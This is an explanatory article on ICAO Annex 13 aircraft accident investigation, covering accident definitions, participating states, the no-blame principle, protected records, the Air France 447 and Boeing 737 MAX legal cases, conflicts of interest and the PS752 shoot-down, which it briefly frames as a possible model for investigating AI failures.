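# ICAO Annex 13 accident investigation, failures of automated systems, and AI

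## What Annex 13 is and how an investigation under it runs

Annex 13 is the set of international rules for investigating aircraft accidents and incidents. It is based on the 1944 Convention on International Civil Aviation, usually called the Chicago Convention. The treaty created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that writes the rules and has 193 member states. The country where an aircraft crashes leads the investigation, and the countries that registered, operated, designed and built the aircraft may take part. The sole objective is to prevent further accidents. ICAO does not take part in most investigations. According to ICAO's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13*, it joins only when the responsible state asks, usually as an observer or to explain the rules. Because airliners depend heavily on software, these investigations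 have produced a detailed public record of how automated systems fail. Annex 13 is also one possible model for investigating failures of artificial intelligence (AI).

Crash investigations need international rules because the evidence is rarely all in one country. Article 1 of the *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1948), published in the United Nations Treaty Series, gives every state complete and exclusive sovereignty over the airspace above its territory, so foreign investigators cannot simply arrive and start work. Yet the engineers who understand the aircraft, and the airline's pilot training records, may be on other continents.

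### The treaty and the rules under it

Article 26 of the Convention sets out the original agreement between states on accident inquiries. It applies when an aircraft of one member state has an accident in the territory of another, and the accident involves death or serious injury or indicates a serious technical defect. The state where the accident happens must open an inquiry and follow the procedure that ICAO recommends, "so far as its laws permit". The state that registered the aircraft may send observers and must receive the report. The article gives no rights to the manufacturer's country or the airline's.

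Under Article 37 of the Convention, ICAO adopts international standards on subjects that include accident investigation. ICAO's Council, a smaller body of states that the full membership elects, issues these standards as "Annexes" to the Convention, a label that Article 54 adopts only "for convenience". Article 38 lets a state depart from a standard it cannot or will not follow, but the state must notify ICAO at once of how its practice differs. If ICAO amends a standard and the state does not change its rules to match, the state has sixty days to give notice. The Council then informs every other state of the difference.

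So a state can lawfully depart from most of Annex 13 as long as it declares the departure. A 1951 Council resolution, which ICAO still reprints in the foreword, allows states to deviate from any provision except the duties that Article 26 itself imposes: to hold the inquiry, to admit observers from the state of registration, and to send that state the report.

The current text is the thirteenth edition, ICAO's *Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2024), which has applied since 28 November 2024. Its rules are either Standards, which use the word "shall", or Recommended Practices, which use "should". States must conform to a Standard or notify the Council if they cannot, but they only endeavour to follow a Recommended Practice. Several steps that a newcomer would expect to be compulsory are only Recommended Practices. The appendices have the same force as the rules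 they belong to, while the notes and attachments are guidance.

Annex 13 also covers much more than Article 26. It applies to accidents involving a country's own aircraft on its own territory and to events in which nobody was hurt, and it gives rights to states that the article does not mention. The foreword justifies this on the grounds that Article 26 does not address these points and so does not forbid them.

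### Accidents, serious incidents and incidents

An event counts as an accident if it happens between the moment the first person boards with the intention of flight and the moment the last such person gets off, and if it meets any one of these tests:

- A person dies or suffers serious injury from being in the aircraft, from direct contact with any part of it, or from direct exposure to jet blast. Natural causes, self-inflicted injuries, injuries that other people inflict, and injuries to stowaways hiding outside the cabin areas do not count.
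- The aircraft suffers damage that weakens its structure or worsens its performance or handling, and that would normally call for major repair or a replacement part. Damage to a single engine, and dents, burst tyres or hail marks, do not count.
- The aircraft is missing or completely inaccessible.

Annex 13 defines a "serious injury" as one that involves more than 48 hours in hospital, starting within seven days of the injury; a broken bone other than a simple fracture of a finger, toe or the nose; cuts that cause severe bleeding or damage nerves, muscles or tendons; injury to an internal organ; second- or third-degree burns, or any burns over more than 5% of the body; or verified exposure to infectious substances or harmful radiation. For statistics, ICAO counts a death within thirty days of the accident as a fatal injury.

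The damage test can give odd results in borderline cases. An engine falling off counts as an accident even when nothing else breaks, but an emergency evacuation down the slides doesn't count unless somebody is seriously injured or the aircraft is significantly damaged.

An incident is any other occurrence in the operation of an aircraft that affects or could affect safety. A serious incident is one with a high probability of an accident, and it differs from an accident "only in the result". Under ICAO's guidance, investigators ask whether the event could credibly have become an accident and what defences remained to prevent one. They consider only the defences that worked or were still in reserve, such as crew training, warning systems or a backup computer. The event was a serious incident if few or no defences remained or if only luck prevented an accident, and an ordinary incident if several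 defences would have had to fail together to cause one. For example, an airliner that lands with too little fuel for a second attempt has had a serious incident, even if nobody is hurt and nothing breaks, because it would have crashed if the runway had been blocked.

This category is important for prevention because it lets investigators study a failure before it has killed anyone. However, they must also judge something that did not happen, which is harder to verify than an injury.

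### Five states and one flight

Suppose an airline based in Kenya leases a jet registered in Ireland. A French company is responsible for the jet's design, and a German company did the final assembly. The jet runs off the runway at Mumbai and breaks up. Annex 13 has a name for each country's role.

| Role | Which state it is | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| State of Occurrence | The state in whose territory the event happens | India |
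| State of Registry | The state that has the aircraft on its register | Ireland |
| State of the Operator | The state where the airline has its principal place of business | Kenya |
| State of Design | The state with jurisdiction over the organisation responsible for the type design | France |
| State of Manufacture | The state with jurisdiction over the organisation responsible for final assembly | Germany |

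In the example, India leads the investigation, and the other four countries may each appoint a representative to take part. Kenya appears separately only because of the lease. Under clause 2.2, the provisions on the State of the Operator apply when the airline has leased, chartered or interchanged the aircraft and the airline's home state has taken over at least some of the duties of the State of Registry. One country often fills several of the five roles. The United States fills all five when an American airline's American-built aircraft crashes in Ohio.

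### From the crash site to the final report

Even before a formal inquiry exists, clause 3.3 requires the State of Occurrence to protect the evidence and keep the aircraft in safe custody, guarded against further damage, weather, theft and unauthorised access. Investigators photograph or otherwise preserve any evidence that might soon disappear.

The State of Occurrence then notifies the other four states under clause 4.1. It also notifies ICAO if the aircraft is a jet aeroplane or has a maximum take-off mass of more than 2,250 kg, a limit that exempts light aircraft. It must send the notification with "a minimum of delay", but there is no deadline in hours. The message covers the aircraft, the operator, the time and place, the casualties and any dangerous goods on board, but the state may not hold it back because details are missing. The four states reply with what they know about the aircraft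 and crew. In a serious incident, the State of Occurrence may not know that an aircraft nearly crashed on its territory, in which case the State of Registry or the State of the Operator has to notify it.

Clause 5.1 requires the State of Occurrence to open an investigation into every accident. It also requires one for serious incidents involving aircraft over 2,250 kg, but only recommends one for those involving lighter aircraft. Ordinary incidents do not have to be investigated. The state may delegate all or part of an investigation to another state or a regional investigation body if both agree. The State of Registry investigates accidents over the high seas, where there is no State of Occurrence.

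If the State of Occurrence does nothing, Clause 5.1.3, a Recommended Practice, allows the other states to ask in writing to take over the investigation, in a fixed order that starts with the State of Registry. If the State of Occurrence consents or does not reply within thirty days, the requesting state should conduct the investigation with whatever information it has. According to a note to the clause, this does not necessarily give the requesting state access to the site, the wreckage or any other evidence in the State of Occurrence.

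Clause 5.5 requires the investigating state to name an investigator-in-charge and start work immediately. Clause 5.6 gives this person "unhampered access" to the wreckage, the flight recorders and the air traffic records, and unrestricted control over them. The accident investigation authority, the body the state has designated for such work, decides the scope of the investigation according to the safety lessons it expects to draw. The investigation of a fatal accident always includes autopsies of the flight crew who died.

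Large aircraft normally carry two recorders, one for measurements from the aircraft's systems and one for sound in the cockpit. Under clause 5.7 the state must arrange to read them out without delay, because an early reading may expose a fault in other aircraft still flying. Many states lack a laboratory for this and use another country's. ICAO advises against opening the recorders, switching them on or copying the originals before the proper read-out. It also advises that the same laboratory read both, so that each recording can help to check the other, and considers the manufacturer's ordinary replay equipment inadequate.

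For an accident to an aircraft of more than 2,250 kg, clauses 7.1 and 7.4 require the investigating state to send a preliminary report to the other states and to ICAO within thirty days, unless it has already filed its fuller data report. Clause 5.4.6 only recommends publishing a preliminary report, also within thirty days, and only for events that draw heightened public attention. A government may therefore comply fully even if it keeps its first findings from the public for a month or permanently.

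One or two people usually investigate the crash of a small private aircraft. For a large investigation, ICAO's *Manual of Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2020) describes specialist groups, such as one on flight operations. Each group's chairperson writes up its facts, analysis and findings and proposes recommendations. The group has to include all the relevant facts, even those that do not bear on its own findings. The investigator-in-charge builds the final report largely from these papers. The body of the report has four parts: factual information, analysis, conclusions and safety recommendations. The conclusions list the causes, the contributing factors or both, and should include the deeper, systemic ones as well as the immediate ones.

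Before publishing its report, the investigating state sends a draft to the other states. Under clause 6.3 they have thirty days to comment, or sixty if one of them gives notice that it needs longer. The investigating state must then either include the substance of a comment in the report or, if the commenting state prefers, append the comment. Appended comments may deal only with specific technical points on which the two sides could not agree. The airline and the manufacturer should also get the draft, through their own governments. According to ICAO's manual, thirty days can be too few when design is in question, since a representative may have to consult several experts, have the draft translated for them, and have their answers translated back.

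Clause 6.5 calls for the investigating state to publish its final report as soon as possible and, "if possible", within twelve months. If the state misses that date, clause 6.6 requires it to publish an interim statement on each anniversary of the event, describing its progress and any safety issues it has found. The state must reopen a closed investigation if new and significant evidence turns up.

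### How often the reports arrive

Most reports miss the twelve-month target. ICAO's manual cites a worldwide review of 1,157 fatal accidents to aircraft of more than 5,700 kg between 1990 and 2016. Of the final reports that were published, 25% came out within a year, 65% within two years, 84% within three and 94% within four. These percentages exclude accidents with no published final report, so the shares would be lower if all the accidents were counted.

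IFALPA's *Infographic* (2026), a leaflet from the international federation of airline pilots' associations, cites a newer review by the International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body. Of the 203 accidents from 2019 to 2023, only 63% had completed reports, which leaves about 75 without one. The two reviews may not cover the same kinds of accident, so they can't be used to show a trend. Both show that the deadline works as a target, and Annex 13 sets no penalty for a state that misses it.

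### Safety recommendations

An investigation can lead to changes through its safety recommendations, which are the investigation authority's proposals for preventing accidents or incidents. The purpose of a recommendation must never be to create a presumption of blame. Under clause 6.8, authorities must recommend urgent preventive action at any stage of the investigation, without waiting for the final report, including to authorities in other countries.

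Under clause 6.10, a state that receives a recommendation has ninety days to reply with what it has done or is considering, or its reasons for doing nothing. It must also track any action it takes, and the state that issued the recommendation must keep a record of the replies. The receiving state may refuse the recommendation, and investigators cannot order a fix because that power belongs to the aviation regulator. The duty to reply within ninety days applies only to states. If an investigator sends a recommendation to a foreign manufacturer, a copy must go to the investigation authority in that company's country, but Annex 13 does not require the company to answer.

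ICAO has a special class of recommendation, the safety recommendation of global concern, for systemic deficiencies that are likely to recur, could have significant consequences worldwide and need timely action. A state that issues one must inform ICAO of the recommendation and the responses to it, even when the recommendation is not addressed to ICAO. Both go into a public database, and this publicity is the only extra pressure that the class adds.

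### How the rules grew

Much of this came after the treaty. The Council adopted the first edition on 11 April 1951, under the title "Aircraft Accident Inquiry". By 1962 ICAO's Assembly, the meeting of all member states, was worried that the country where a large modern transport aircraft crashed might know little about the aircraft. It wanted experts from the manufacturing country to be available to investigators, and findings about airworthiness to reach that country quickly. The first amendment, in 1965, therefore gave the State of Manufacture rights and obligations.

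Annex 13 had no provision on the objective of an investigation until a 1975 amendment, which also gave certain investigation records a privileged status. In 1994 the Council added the State of Design and serious incidents to the Annex, and called for safety investigations to be kept separate from any judicial or administrative proceedings over blame. The Standard requiring every state to have an independent investigation authority dates from 2016, sixty-five years after the first edition. Until then, a state could comply with the Annex without one. In 2020 the Council created a formal class of recommendations of global concern.

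The nineteenth amendment, adopted in 2024, produced the current edition of Annex 13. ICAO announced in March 2026 that the twentieth will not apply until 23 November 2028.

One part of the nineteenth amendment takes effect later than the rest, on 26 November 2026. It extends the rules to remotely piloted aircraft that hold an international airworthiness certificate or fly under an operator authorisation, and it adds the pilot's ground station and the data link to the aircraft to the evidence that investigators control. The definition still requires a pilot, so it would exclude an aircraft that flew itself with nobody at a remote station, although a state may choose to investigate an accident involving one if it expects to learn something.

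## Finding causes without assigning blame

Clause 3.1 of ICAO's Annex 13, a Standard, makes prevention the sole objective of an investigation and rules out apportioning blame or liability as a purpose. Clause 5.4.1, also a Standard, requires the investigation to be separate from any judicial or administrative proceedings that apportion blame.

The definitions apply the same principle to the wording of reports. A cause is an action, omission, event or condition that led to the accident. A contributing factor is one whose absence would have made the accident less likely or its consequences less severe. Under both definitions, identifying a cause or contributing factor does not imply fault or administrative, civil or criminal liability.

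Suppose a mechanic skips a step and an aircraft later crashes. The investigators may name the omission as a contributing factor if the crash would have been less likely without it. They don't decide whether the mechanic was careless, but a court usually has to, and it must also decide whether the carelessness caused the deaths, using the standard of proof its law sets. A no-blame report can therefore contain very unflattering facts, and readers can often work out whom they would blame.

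### What the principle does not promise

The no-blame principle limits what investigators do but gives nobody immunity. A pilot whose mistake appears in a report can still lose a licence, face a lawsuit or go to prison. Annex 13 allows for a criminal inquiry running at the same time, with its own experts, and clause 5.10 requires states to recognise the need for coordination between the two. For example, if the court and the investigators both want the flight recorders, ICAO suggests that a court official carry them to the laboratory, so that the court keeps custody while the investigators get their data.

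Confidentiality comes from a different rule, clause 5.12, which covers only certain records and has exceptions.

"Just culture" is different again, because it concerns how employers and regulators treat their people. EU Regulation 376/2014, on the reporting of aviation incidents, defines it as a culture in which front-line staff are not punished for actions in keeping with their training and experience, but gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts are not tolerated. A just culture therefore still assigns blame in the worst cases, and someone has to decide which cases those are, though investigators under Annex 13 do not. The safety researcher Sidney Dekker has argued that the hard question is who gets to decide, since colleagues may see an honest mistake where a prosecutor sees gross negligence.

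### The records that states must protect

Clause 5.12 forbids the investigating state to release certain records for any purpose other than accident or incident investigation, unless an authority that the state has designated decides that the case for release is stronger. The records are:

- cockpit voice recordings, images recorded on board, and transcripts of either
- statements that people gave to the investigators
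- communications between people involved in operating the aircraft
- medical or private information about the people involved
- air traffic control recordings and their transcripts
- analysis and opinions by the investigators and by accredited representatives, the people other states appoint to take part
- the draft final report

This list does not include the flight data recorder's measurements, an airline's maintenance logs or a manufacturer's emails, but it does include the investigators' opinions about the measurements. The list is a minimum that mainly covers what people say, either at work or to an investigator, and States should consider whether other records need the same protection. States must direct anyone who wants a record to its original source where they can, and investigators should keep only copies. A prosecutor who wants a pilot's training file therefore asks the airline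 for it, and the investigation does not keep existing evidence from the courts.

Protection continues after the final report comes out. The report may include protected material that is relevant to the analysis, but the authority must not publish the names of the people involved. Clause 5.12.5 requires states to keep cockpit audio from the public altogether, although a court may still hear it in a closed session.

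Appendix 2 to Annex 13 sets out how to decide on exceptions, in what it calls a balancing test. If someone wants a record for criminal, civil, administrative or disciplinary proceedings, the designated authority must first be satisfied that the proceedings cannot settle a significant disputed fact without it. The authority then weighs the benefit of release against the likely harm to this investigation and future ones, at home and abroad. The appendix lists nine factors to consider, including:

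- the purpose for which the record was made
- what the requester intends to do with it
- whether the person concerned consents
- whether a summary or a version without names would be enough
- whether the record reasonably indicates gross negligence, wilful misconduct or criminal intent

The appendix does not weight these factors, so two careful authorities could reach opposite decisions on the same record. The designated authority can be a court, in which case the judicial system both seeks the evidence and decides whether it may have it. A state may instead apply the test once to a whole category of records and write the result into law.

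A British case shows that the test can protect some of an investigation's records and not others. In 2015 a vintage jet crashed onto a road during an air show at Shoreham, killing eleven people. The pilot survived. The police asked the High Court for the investigators' records. In 2016 the court, applying the European Union's version of the test, released footage from cockpit cameras but refused to release the pilot's statements to the investigators. The judges thought releasing the statements would deter future witnesses from speaking candidly.

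### Whether a court may use the final report

Final reports are public, so clause 5.12 does not protect them. Appendix 2 only recommends that states consider limiting their use in proceedings about blame. A state could hold a separate inquiry into blame, let courts use the facts in a report but not its analysis and conclusions, or exclude the whole report. The appendix also recommends that states consider not compelling investigators to give opinions on blame in court.

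Section 1154(b) of title 49 of the US Code bars the use of any part of an accident report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigation authority, as evidence in a damages suit over matters in the report. The NTSB's regulations apply this ban to reports that contain the Board's own conclusions, including the probable cause. Lawyers may still use its investigators' factual reports, and its employees may testify about facts but not offer expert opinions. The ban does not cover criminal trials or, by its wording, reports by foreign authorities, even when the aircraft is American.

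The European Union has done more to protect records and manage the overlap with prosecutors. EU Regulation 996/2010 restricts the use of flight data recorder measurements, which clause 5.12 does not cover. It also requires investigators and judicial authorities to agree in advance on how to share sites and evidence. Investigators need the judicial authority's agreement before running a test that might alter or destroy evidence, but they can generally go ahead if they have not received it within two weeks.

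However, the regulation does not ban the final report from court. In *Rogers v Hoyle* (2014), a suit over a fatal biplane crash, the English Court of Appeal admitted the British investigators' report as evidence, despite the objection that this would make witnesses less willing to talk. A bereaved family can therefore rely on the national authority's analysis in a London court, though not in a New York court.

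### Does protection produce more lessons?

The usual argument for protecting witnesses has three steps:

1. People involved in an accident know things that nobody else knows.
2. They will withhold this knowledge if others can use it against them.
3. If the law protects what they say, investigators will therefore learn more and prevent more accidents.

In a note to clause 5.12.2, ICAO likewise warns that people may stop disclosing such information openly to investigators if states release it when safety does not require them to.

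Some knowledge exists only in people's heads. A recorder can show that a pilot pulled a lever, but not what the pilot expected the lever to do. How much this matters varies between accidents. Everyone on board died in the Air France 447 crash and in both 737 MAX crashes, so the living people who knew the most worked for airlines, manufacturers and regulators. Much of what they knew was also in company documents, which clause 5.12 mostly does not cover.

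The best evidence that people withhold information out of fear comes from incident reporting schemes. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began a voluntary programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA took over as a neutral party, and its Aviation Safety Reporting System has run since 1976. NASA staff remove names from the reports, and the FAA may not use them for enforcement. Someone who reports an inadvertent violation within ten days can usually also avoid a fine or suspension. NASA has received well over a million reports.

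This is good evidence that many people will report their own mistakes if they are protected. It is weaker evidence of what they would do without protection, and some of them presumably file mainly to avoid the penalty. The protection also does not cover criminal offences or accidents, which are the events that matter most under Annex 13.

In 2001, Denmark passed a law that gave confidentiality and protection from punishment to aviation staff who reported incidents. Reports to the country's air traffic control provider rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year afterwards. The law also penalised failing to report, so protection may not account for the whole increase, but fear of punishment had very likely discouraged some reports before.

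People also withhold information for reasons other than fear of blame. The 737 MAX had software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. US prosecutors alleged that two Boeing employees intentionally misled the FAA about changes to MCAS. The alleged deception took place before either crash, so a promise to protect accident witnesses would probably have made no difference.

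The final step, from more candour to fewer accidents, is the hardest to test. It depends on regulators and companies acting on what investigators learn. Comparing accident rates between countries would not be conclusive, because countries that protect witnesses well probably also differ in their training, equipment and regulation. The argument looks strong for individuals who make ordinary mistakes, but much weaker for organisations with money at stake.

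### What victims are owed

The main objection to the no-blame principle is that people who lose relatives in a crash are owed accountability as well as lessons. Accountability may also prevent accidents, if a company that expects punishment takes more care. The standard reply is that clause 5.4.1 separates the investigation from the courts but still lets the courts act.

This reply requires witnesses who could still be prosecuted to trust that their statements to investigators will stay out of the criminal file. The more readily courts obtain those statements, the less reason witnesses have to speak freely. The reply also assumes that the courts will hold somebody to account, and recent cases in France and the United States had very different results.

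### The French criminal case over Air France 447

Air France flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked its airspeed probes, the autopilot had disconnected and the crew had lost control. France's investigation authority, the BEA, published its final report in July 2012.

The criminal case lasted far longer. Investigating judges commissioned their own experts and dismissed the case in 2019, but an appeal court later sent Air France and Airbus to trial. In April 2023 a Paris court acquitted both companies. It found some errors of "imprudence" but "no indisputable link of causality" with the accident, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026).

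On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal overturned the acquittal of Air France and Airbus and convicted both companies of involuntary manslaughter. It fined each €225,000, the maximum. The Standard's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026) reports that the court held them "solely and entirely responsible". The aviation magazine Airways reports that the court called the crash a "foretold catastrophe" that could have been prevented by acting on known risks, including iced probes and inadequate pilot training.

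Airbus has appealed to the Court of Cassation, which reviews questions of law. In its statement *AF447 Flight* (2026), the company objects that the conviction contradicts the 2019 dismissal, the prosecution's position at the first trial and the 2023 acquittal.

The two inquiries remained separate in their methods and conclusions. The 2023 court accepted that the companies had been imprudent but required a certain causal link to the deaths, whereas under Annex 13 a factor need only have made an accident more likely or more severe. The appeal court's finding of sole responsibility is the kind of judgment that Annex 13 investigators may not make. The European regulator ordered airlines to remove that model of airspeed probe in 2009, without waiting for the courts. But nobody can tell from the outcome whether staff at Air France or Airbus told the BEA less because they feared prosecution.

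French prosecutors also bring cases over crashes in which France had none of the five roles under Annex 13. On 28 September 2026, a Paris court imposed the same maximum fine on the Spanish airline Swiftair for involuntary homicide, according to allAfrica's *Crash du vol Air Algérie en 2014* (2026). Swiftair owned the American-built MD-83 that crashed in Mali in July 2014 while on charter to Air Algérie, and French citizens were among the dead. A witness weighing the legal risk of speaking therefore has to consider the victims' countries as well as those taking part in the investigation.

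### The US criminal case against Boeing

US prosecutors charged Boeing with deceiving the regulator, not with causing the deaths of the 346 people killed in the two 737 MAX crashes. In January 2021, after a two-year investigation, they filed one count of conspiracy to defraud the United States and, on the same day, a deferred prosecution agreement. Under the agreement, Boeing admitted responsibility for the acts charged, and the government held off prosecuting as long as the company kept to the terms.

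Boeing admitted that its employees had misled the FAA. In March 2022, a Texas jury acquitted Mark Forkner, the company's former chief technical pilot and the only person to stand trial over the deception.

The prosecutors had not consulted the victims' families about the 2021 agreement because they believed, wrongly, that the families did not count as crime victims under US law. The chronology in the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company* traces what followed:

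- **October 2022:** The trial court ruled that Boeing's conspiracy had directly harmed those who died, so the relatives representing them had victims' rights.
- **May 2024:** The Department decided that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run an adequate programme to prevent and detect fraud.
- **December 2024:** The trial court rejected a plea agreement that the two sides had negotiated.
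- **May 2025:** The Department and Boeing signed a non-prosecution agreement instead.
- **November 2025:** The court granted the Department's request to dismiss the charge.

Under the 2025 deal, Boeing agreed to pay or invest another $1.1 billion in fines, compensation for the families, and internal safety and quality measures, according to Fortune (2025). Insurance Journal (2026) quotes Reed O'Connor, the judge who dismissed the charge, as saying that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability to ensure the safety of the flying public". But O'Connor concluded that the court had no authority to reject the government's decision.

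The families appealed, and lost on 31 March 2026. In the Fifth Circuit's *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), three judges held that the challenge to the 2021 agreement was moot because Boeing's breach had released the government from it. They found that prosecutors had properly consulted the families about the 2025 agreement in a video call two weeks before signing. They also held that the law on victims' rights gave the court no power to review whether the dismissal served the public interest.

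The families' lawyer attacked the ruling in a law blog post, *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). The post noted that the same court had called the challenge to the 2021 agreement premature in 2023 and now called it too late. In April, Chiem (2026) reported in *737 Max Families Ask Full 5th Circ. To Weigh DOJ-Boeing Deal* that the families had asked the full court to review the decision.

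This is a serious problem for the standard reply to victims. Keeping the courts separate from the investigation worked as intended. The prosecutors had their own powers and pursued a deception that is a crime whether or not an aircraft crashes. But the company never stood trial, and the families could not make the government try it.

The families have had more success in civil court. In August 2026 a Chicago jury awarded $29 million to the family of an Irish-born United Nations employee who died in the Ethiopian crash, according to CP24's *U.S. jury awards US$29M damages to Boeing 737 Max victim's family* (2026). His widow, Naoise Connolly Ryan, is the lead petitioner in the Fifth Circuit case. Finn (2026), in *Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash*, reported that she heard Boeing admit full responsibility for the crash in a public courtroom for the first time, more than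 seven years after it happened.

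## Which states take part and how conflicts of interest are handled

Under clause 5.18 of Annex 13, four states may each appoint an accredited representative to an investigation: the states where the aircraft was registered, designed and built, and the state where its operator is based. The representative normally comes from that state's own accident investigation authority. Appointing one is optional unless the aircraft weighs more than 2,250 kg and the investigating state specifically asks for a representative, in which case clause 5.22 requires it. Annex 13 gives the governments of bereaved families only a small role in the investigation, and gives the families themselves none.

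Any other state that supplies information, facilities or experts at the investigators' request may appoint a representative under clause 5.23, though the investigating state may limit that person's role to the matter the other state helped with. The state that built the engines has no automatic right to take part but may ask to join. After a Yeti Airlines turboprop crashed in Nepal in January 2023, Nepal remained in charge of the investigation but used a laboratory in Singapore to analyse the flight recorders. AIN's *Aviation Heeds Lessons from ICAO Annex 13* (2023) lists French and Canadian investigators, the European regulator and the engine maker, Pratt & Whitney Canada, among those who helped.

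### What a representative may do

Clause 5.25 lets an accredited representative take part in all aspects of the investigation, under the control of the investigator-in-charge. A state may have much weaker rights even if most of the dead were its citizens. Clause 5.27 lets a state whose citizens died or were seriously injured send an expert, whose rights compare with an accredited representative's as follows.

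| Right | State of Registry, Operator, Design or Manufacture | State whose citizens were killed or seriously injured |
|---|---|---|
| Visit the crash site | Yes | Yes |
| Examine the wreckage | Yes | No |
| See the evidence | All relevant evidence, as soon as possible | Facts approved for public release, and news of progress |
| Suggest questions for witnesses | Yes | No |
| Attend recorder read-outs, tests and simulations | Yes | No |
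| Join deliberations on causes and recommendations | Yes | No |
| Comment on the draft report | Yes | Only if the investigating state chooses to consult it |
| Receive the final report | Yes | Yes |

The right to take part in the deliberations is probably the most valuable of these, because a representative can hear and challenge a theory about the cause while the investigators are still forming it, months before the draft report goes out for comment. But representatives have no vote, and according to a note to the clause, the form of their participation also depends on the investigating state's procedures.

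In return, clause 5.26 requires representatives and their advisers to hand over all the relevant information they have, and not to reveal the investigation's progress or findings without the investigating state's consent. They may still report to their own governments so that those governments can act on a danger. If a test in India exposed a fault in an American component, the US representative could warn the FAA immediately but could not announce it to the press. Under clause 6.8.1, a participating state may also issue its own safety recommendations after coordinating with the investigating state.

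The unequal rights make sense if the only aim is prevention, because the four main states have the aircraft's and airline's records and can order changes. The United Kingdom lost more than fifty citizens on Air India flight 171 in June 2025, but those deaths gave British investigators no special knowledge of the aircraft. However, a state with many dead and no aircraft industry at stake may have fewer conflicts of interest than any other government involved, and the rules keep it out of the discussion of causes.

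### The manufacturer's engineers

The States of Design and Manufacture may appoint advisers whom the manufacturer proposes (clause 5.20), but the State of Registry or the State of the Operator must appoint at least one adviser whom the airline proposes (clause 5.19). These advisers work under the supervision of their accredited representative. If neither the State of Design nor the State of Manufacture appoints a representative, ICAO recommends that investigators invite the manufacturer directly. Nobody from the manufacturer's home authority then supervises its staff.

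Investigators need the manufacturer's engineers because much of the relevant knowledge exists only within the company. The people who wrote the logic of a flight control computer can explain what a fault code means and how to reproduce the fault on a test bench. An authority that handles one airliner crash in a decade can't employ experts on every type of aircraft. The manufacturer also has to design any repair, and it can start sooner if its staff see the evidence early.

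A manufacturer that takes part in an investigation has a conflict of interest, because it faces lawsuits and lost sales if the investigators find fault with its product. Its engineers could influence the result without lying. They could suggest tests that are likely to point to other causes, answer only the questions they are asked, or offer a detailed theory of pilot error that nobody else in the investigation has the data to rebut.

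The NTSB runs its domestic investigations in a similar way, called the party system. NTSB staff collect the facts with help from specialists supplied by the companies, unions and agencies whose staff or products played a part in the accident. The NTSB doesn't let lawyers or insurers' representatives take part. It also excludes the parties from analyzing the facts and drafting the report, although they may submit proposed findings.

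Annex 13 allows companies more access to deliberations than the NTSB does. Accredited representatives may take part, and so may their advisers, as far as the representatives need them. A Boeing engineer serving as an adviser could therefore sit in on a discussion of causes in another country, while the NTSB would hold the same discussion in Washington without Boeing.

The best-known study of the party system is *Safety in the Skies* (1999), which the NTSB commissioned from the US research organisation RAND. It found an inherent conflict of interest, because the parties are often also the likely defendants in lawsuits after a crash. It recommended that the NTSB rely less on the party system in complex, high-stakes cases and bring in independent experts from universities and government laboratories, but it did not recommend abolishing the system. An Annex 13 investigation can also bring in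 independent experts, since the rules let the investigating state call on the best technical expertise from any source.

Several safeguards limit a company's influence on the investigation. The investigator-in-charge controls the evidence and the tests. The airline and the manufacturer often have opposing interests, so a manufacturer that blames the crew can expect the airline's advisers to object. Disagreements over the final text can also become public, either when comments are appended to the report or when the objecting authorities publish their own, as the NTSB and the BEA did over Ethiopia's report on the second 737 MAX crash.

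Supervision by the accredited representative is a more doubtful safeguard. The NTSB is independent of the FAA and Boeing, but it is still a US agency, and Boeing is a leading US exporter. Annex 13 also sets no penalty for an adviser who breaks the rules. The NTSB can penalize parties to its own investigations, and it did so in June 2024 after Boeing gave journalists unreleased details about the door plug that blew out of an Alaska Airlines jet that January. Boeing remained a party but lost access to the investigative information. Such a penalty can also hurt the investigation, which still needs the company's engineers.

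### What independence requires

Clause 3.2 requires every state to have an accident investigation authority that is independent of its aviation authorities and of other entities that could interfere with an investigation or its objectivity. Clause 5.4 makes that body independent in running the investigation and gives it unrestricted authority over how the investigation is conducted. Both clauses are Standards. Investigators often have to criticise the regulator, which may have certified the aircraft, licensed the pilots or overlooked an airline's poor maintenance.

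The rules don't require investigators to be completely separate from government. Britain's investigators belong to the Department for Transport and still have a reputation for independence. Investigators' independence depends more on what the law says about their powers, and whether ministers respect that law, than on their place in government.

Many states do poorly on this part of the rules. Canada's *ICAO Efforts to Enhance the Credibility and Transparency of Annex 13*, a 2022 working paper for the ICAO Assembly, cited ICAO safety audits in which the average state had effectively implemented 57% of what the audits check on accident investigation, the lowest score of any area. The score also covers training and procedures, so it does not show how many states lack an independent authority. ICAO's audit report for 2016 to 2018 had listed creating an independent authority and separating its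 work from judicial investigations as recurrent problems.

### Iran and flight PS752

Iranian forces fired two missiles at Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 on 8 January 2020, minutes after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran denied shooting down the aircraft for three days before admitting it. A shoot-down counts as an accident under Annex 13 because the exception for injuries inflicted by other people does not cover damage to the aircraft. As the State of Occurrence, Iran had to investigate an act of its own armed forces.

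The investigators worked within Iran's civil aviation organisation, which is also the regulator. This is hard to reconcile with clause 3.2. France's BEA did not read the flight recorders until July 2020, six months after the crash. In March 2021 the Iranian investigators reported that a missile operator had mistaken the airliner for a hostile target after an error in aligning the missile unit's equipment. The head of Canada's Transportation Safety Board objected that the report described what had happened but did not explain why.

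Foreign specialists could confirm what the recorders held, but the rest of the explanation lay in a military unit's records and orders, which only Iran could disclose.

Canada, which lost 55 citizens on the flight, presented its 2022 working paper with the support of the European Union's members and others. The paper describes this problem without naming an accident. Canada argued that a state with a possible role in bringing down an aircraft has an incentive to override its investigators, mishandle evidence, delay the work or keep it secret. Even if that state follows every rule, others may see its actions as an attempt to minimise its responsibility or shift the blame. They may then ignore its safety recommendations, so the investigation may not help prevent future accidents.

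### Ukraine and flight MH17

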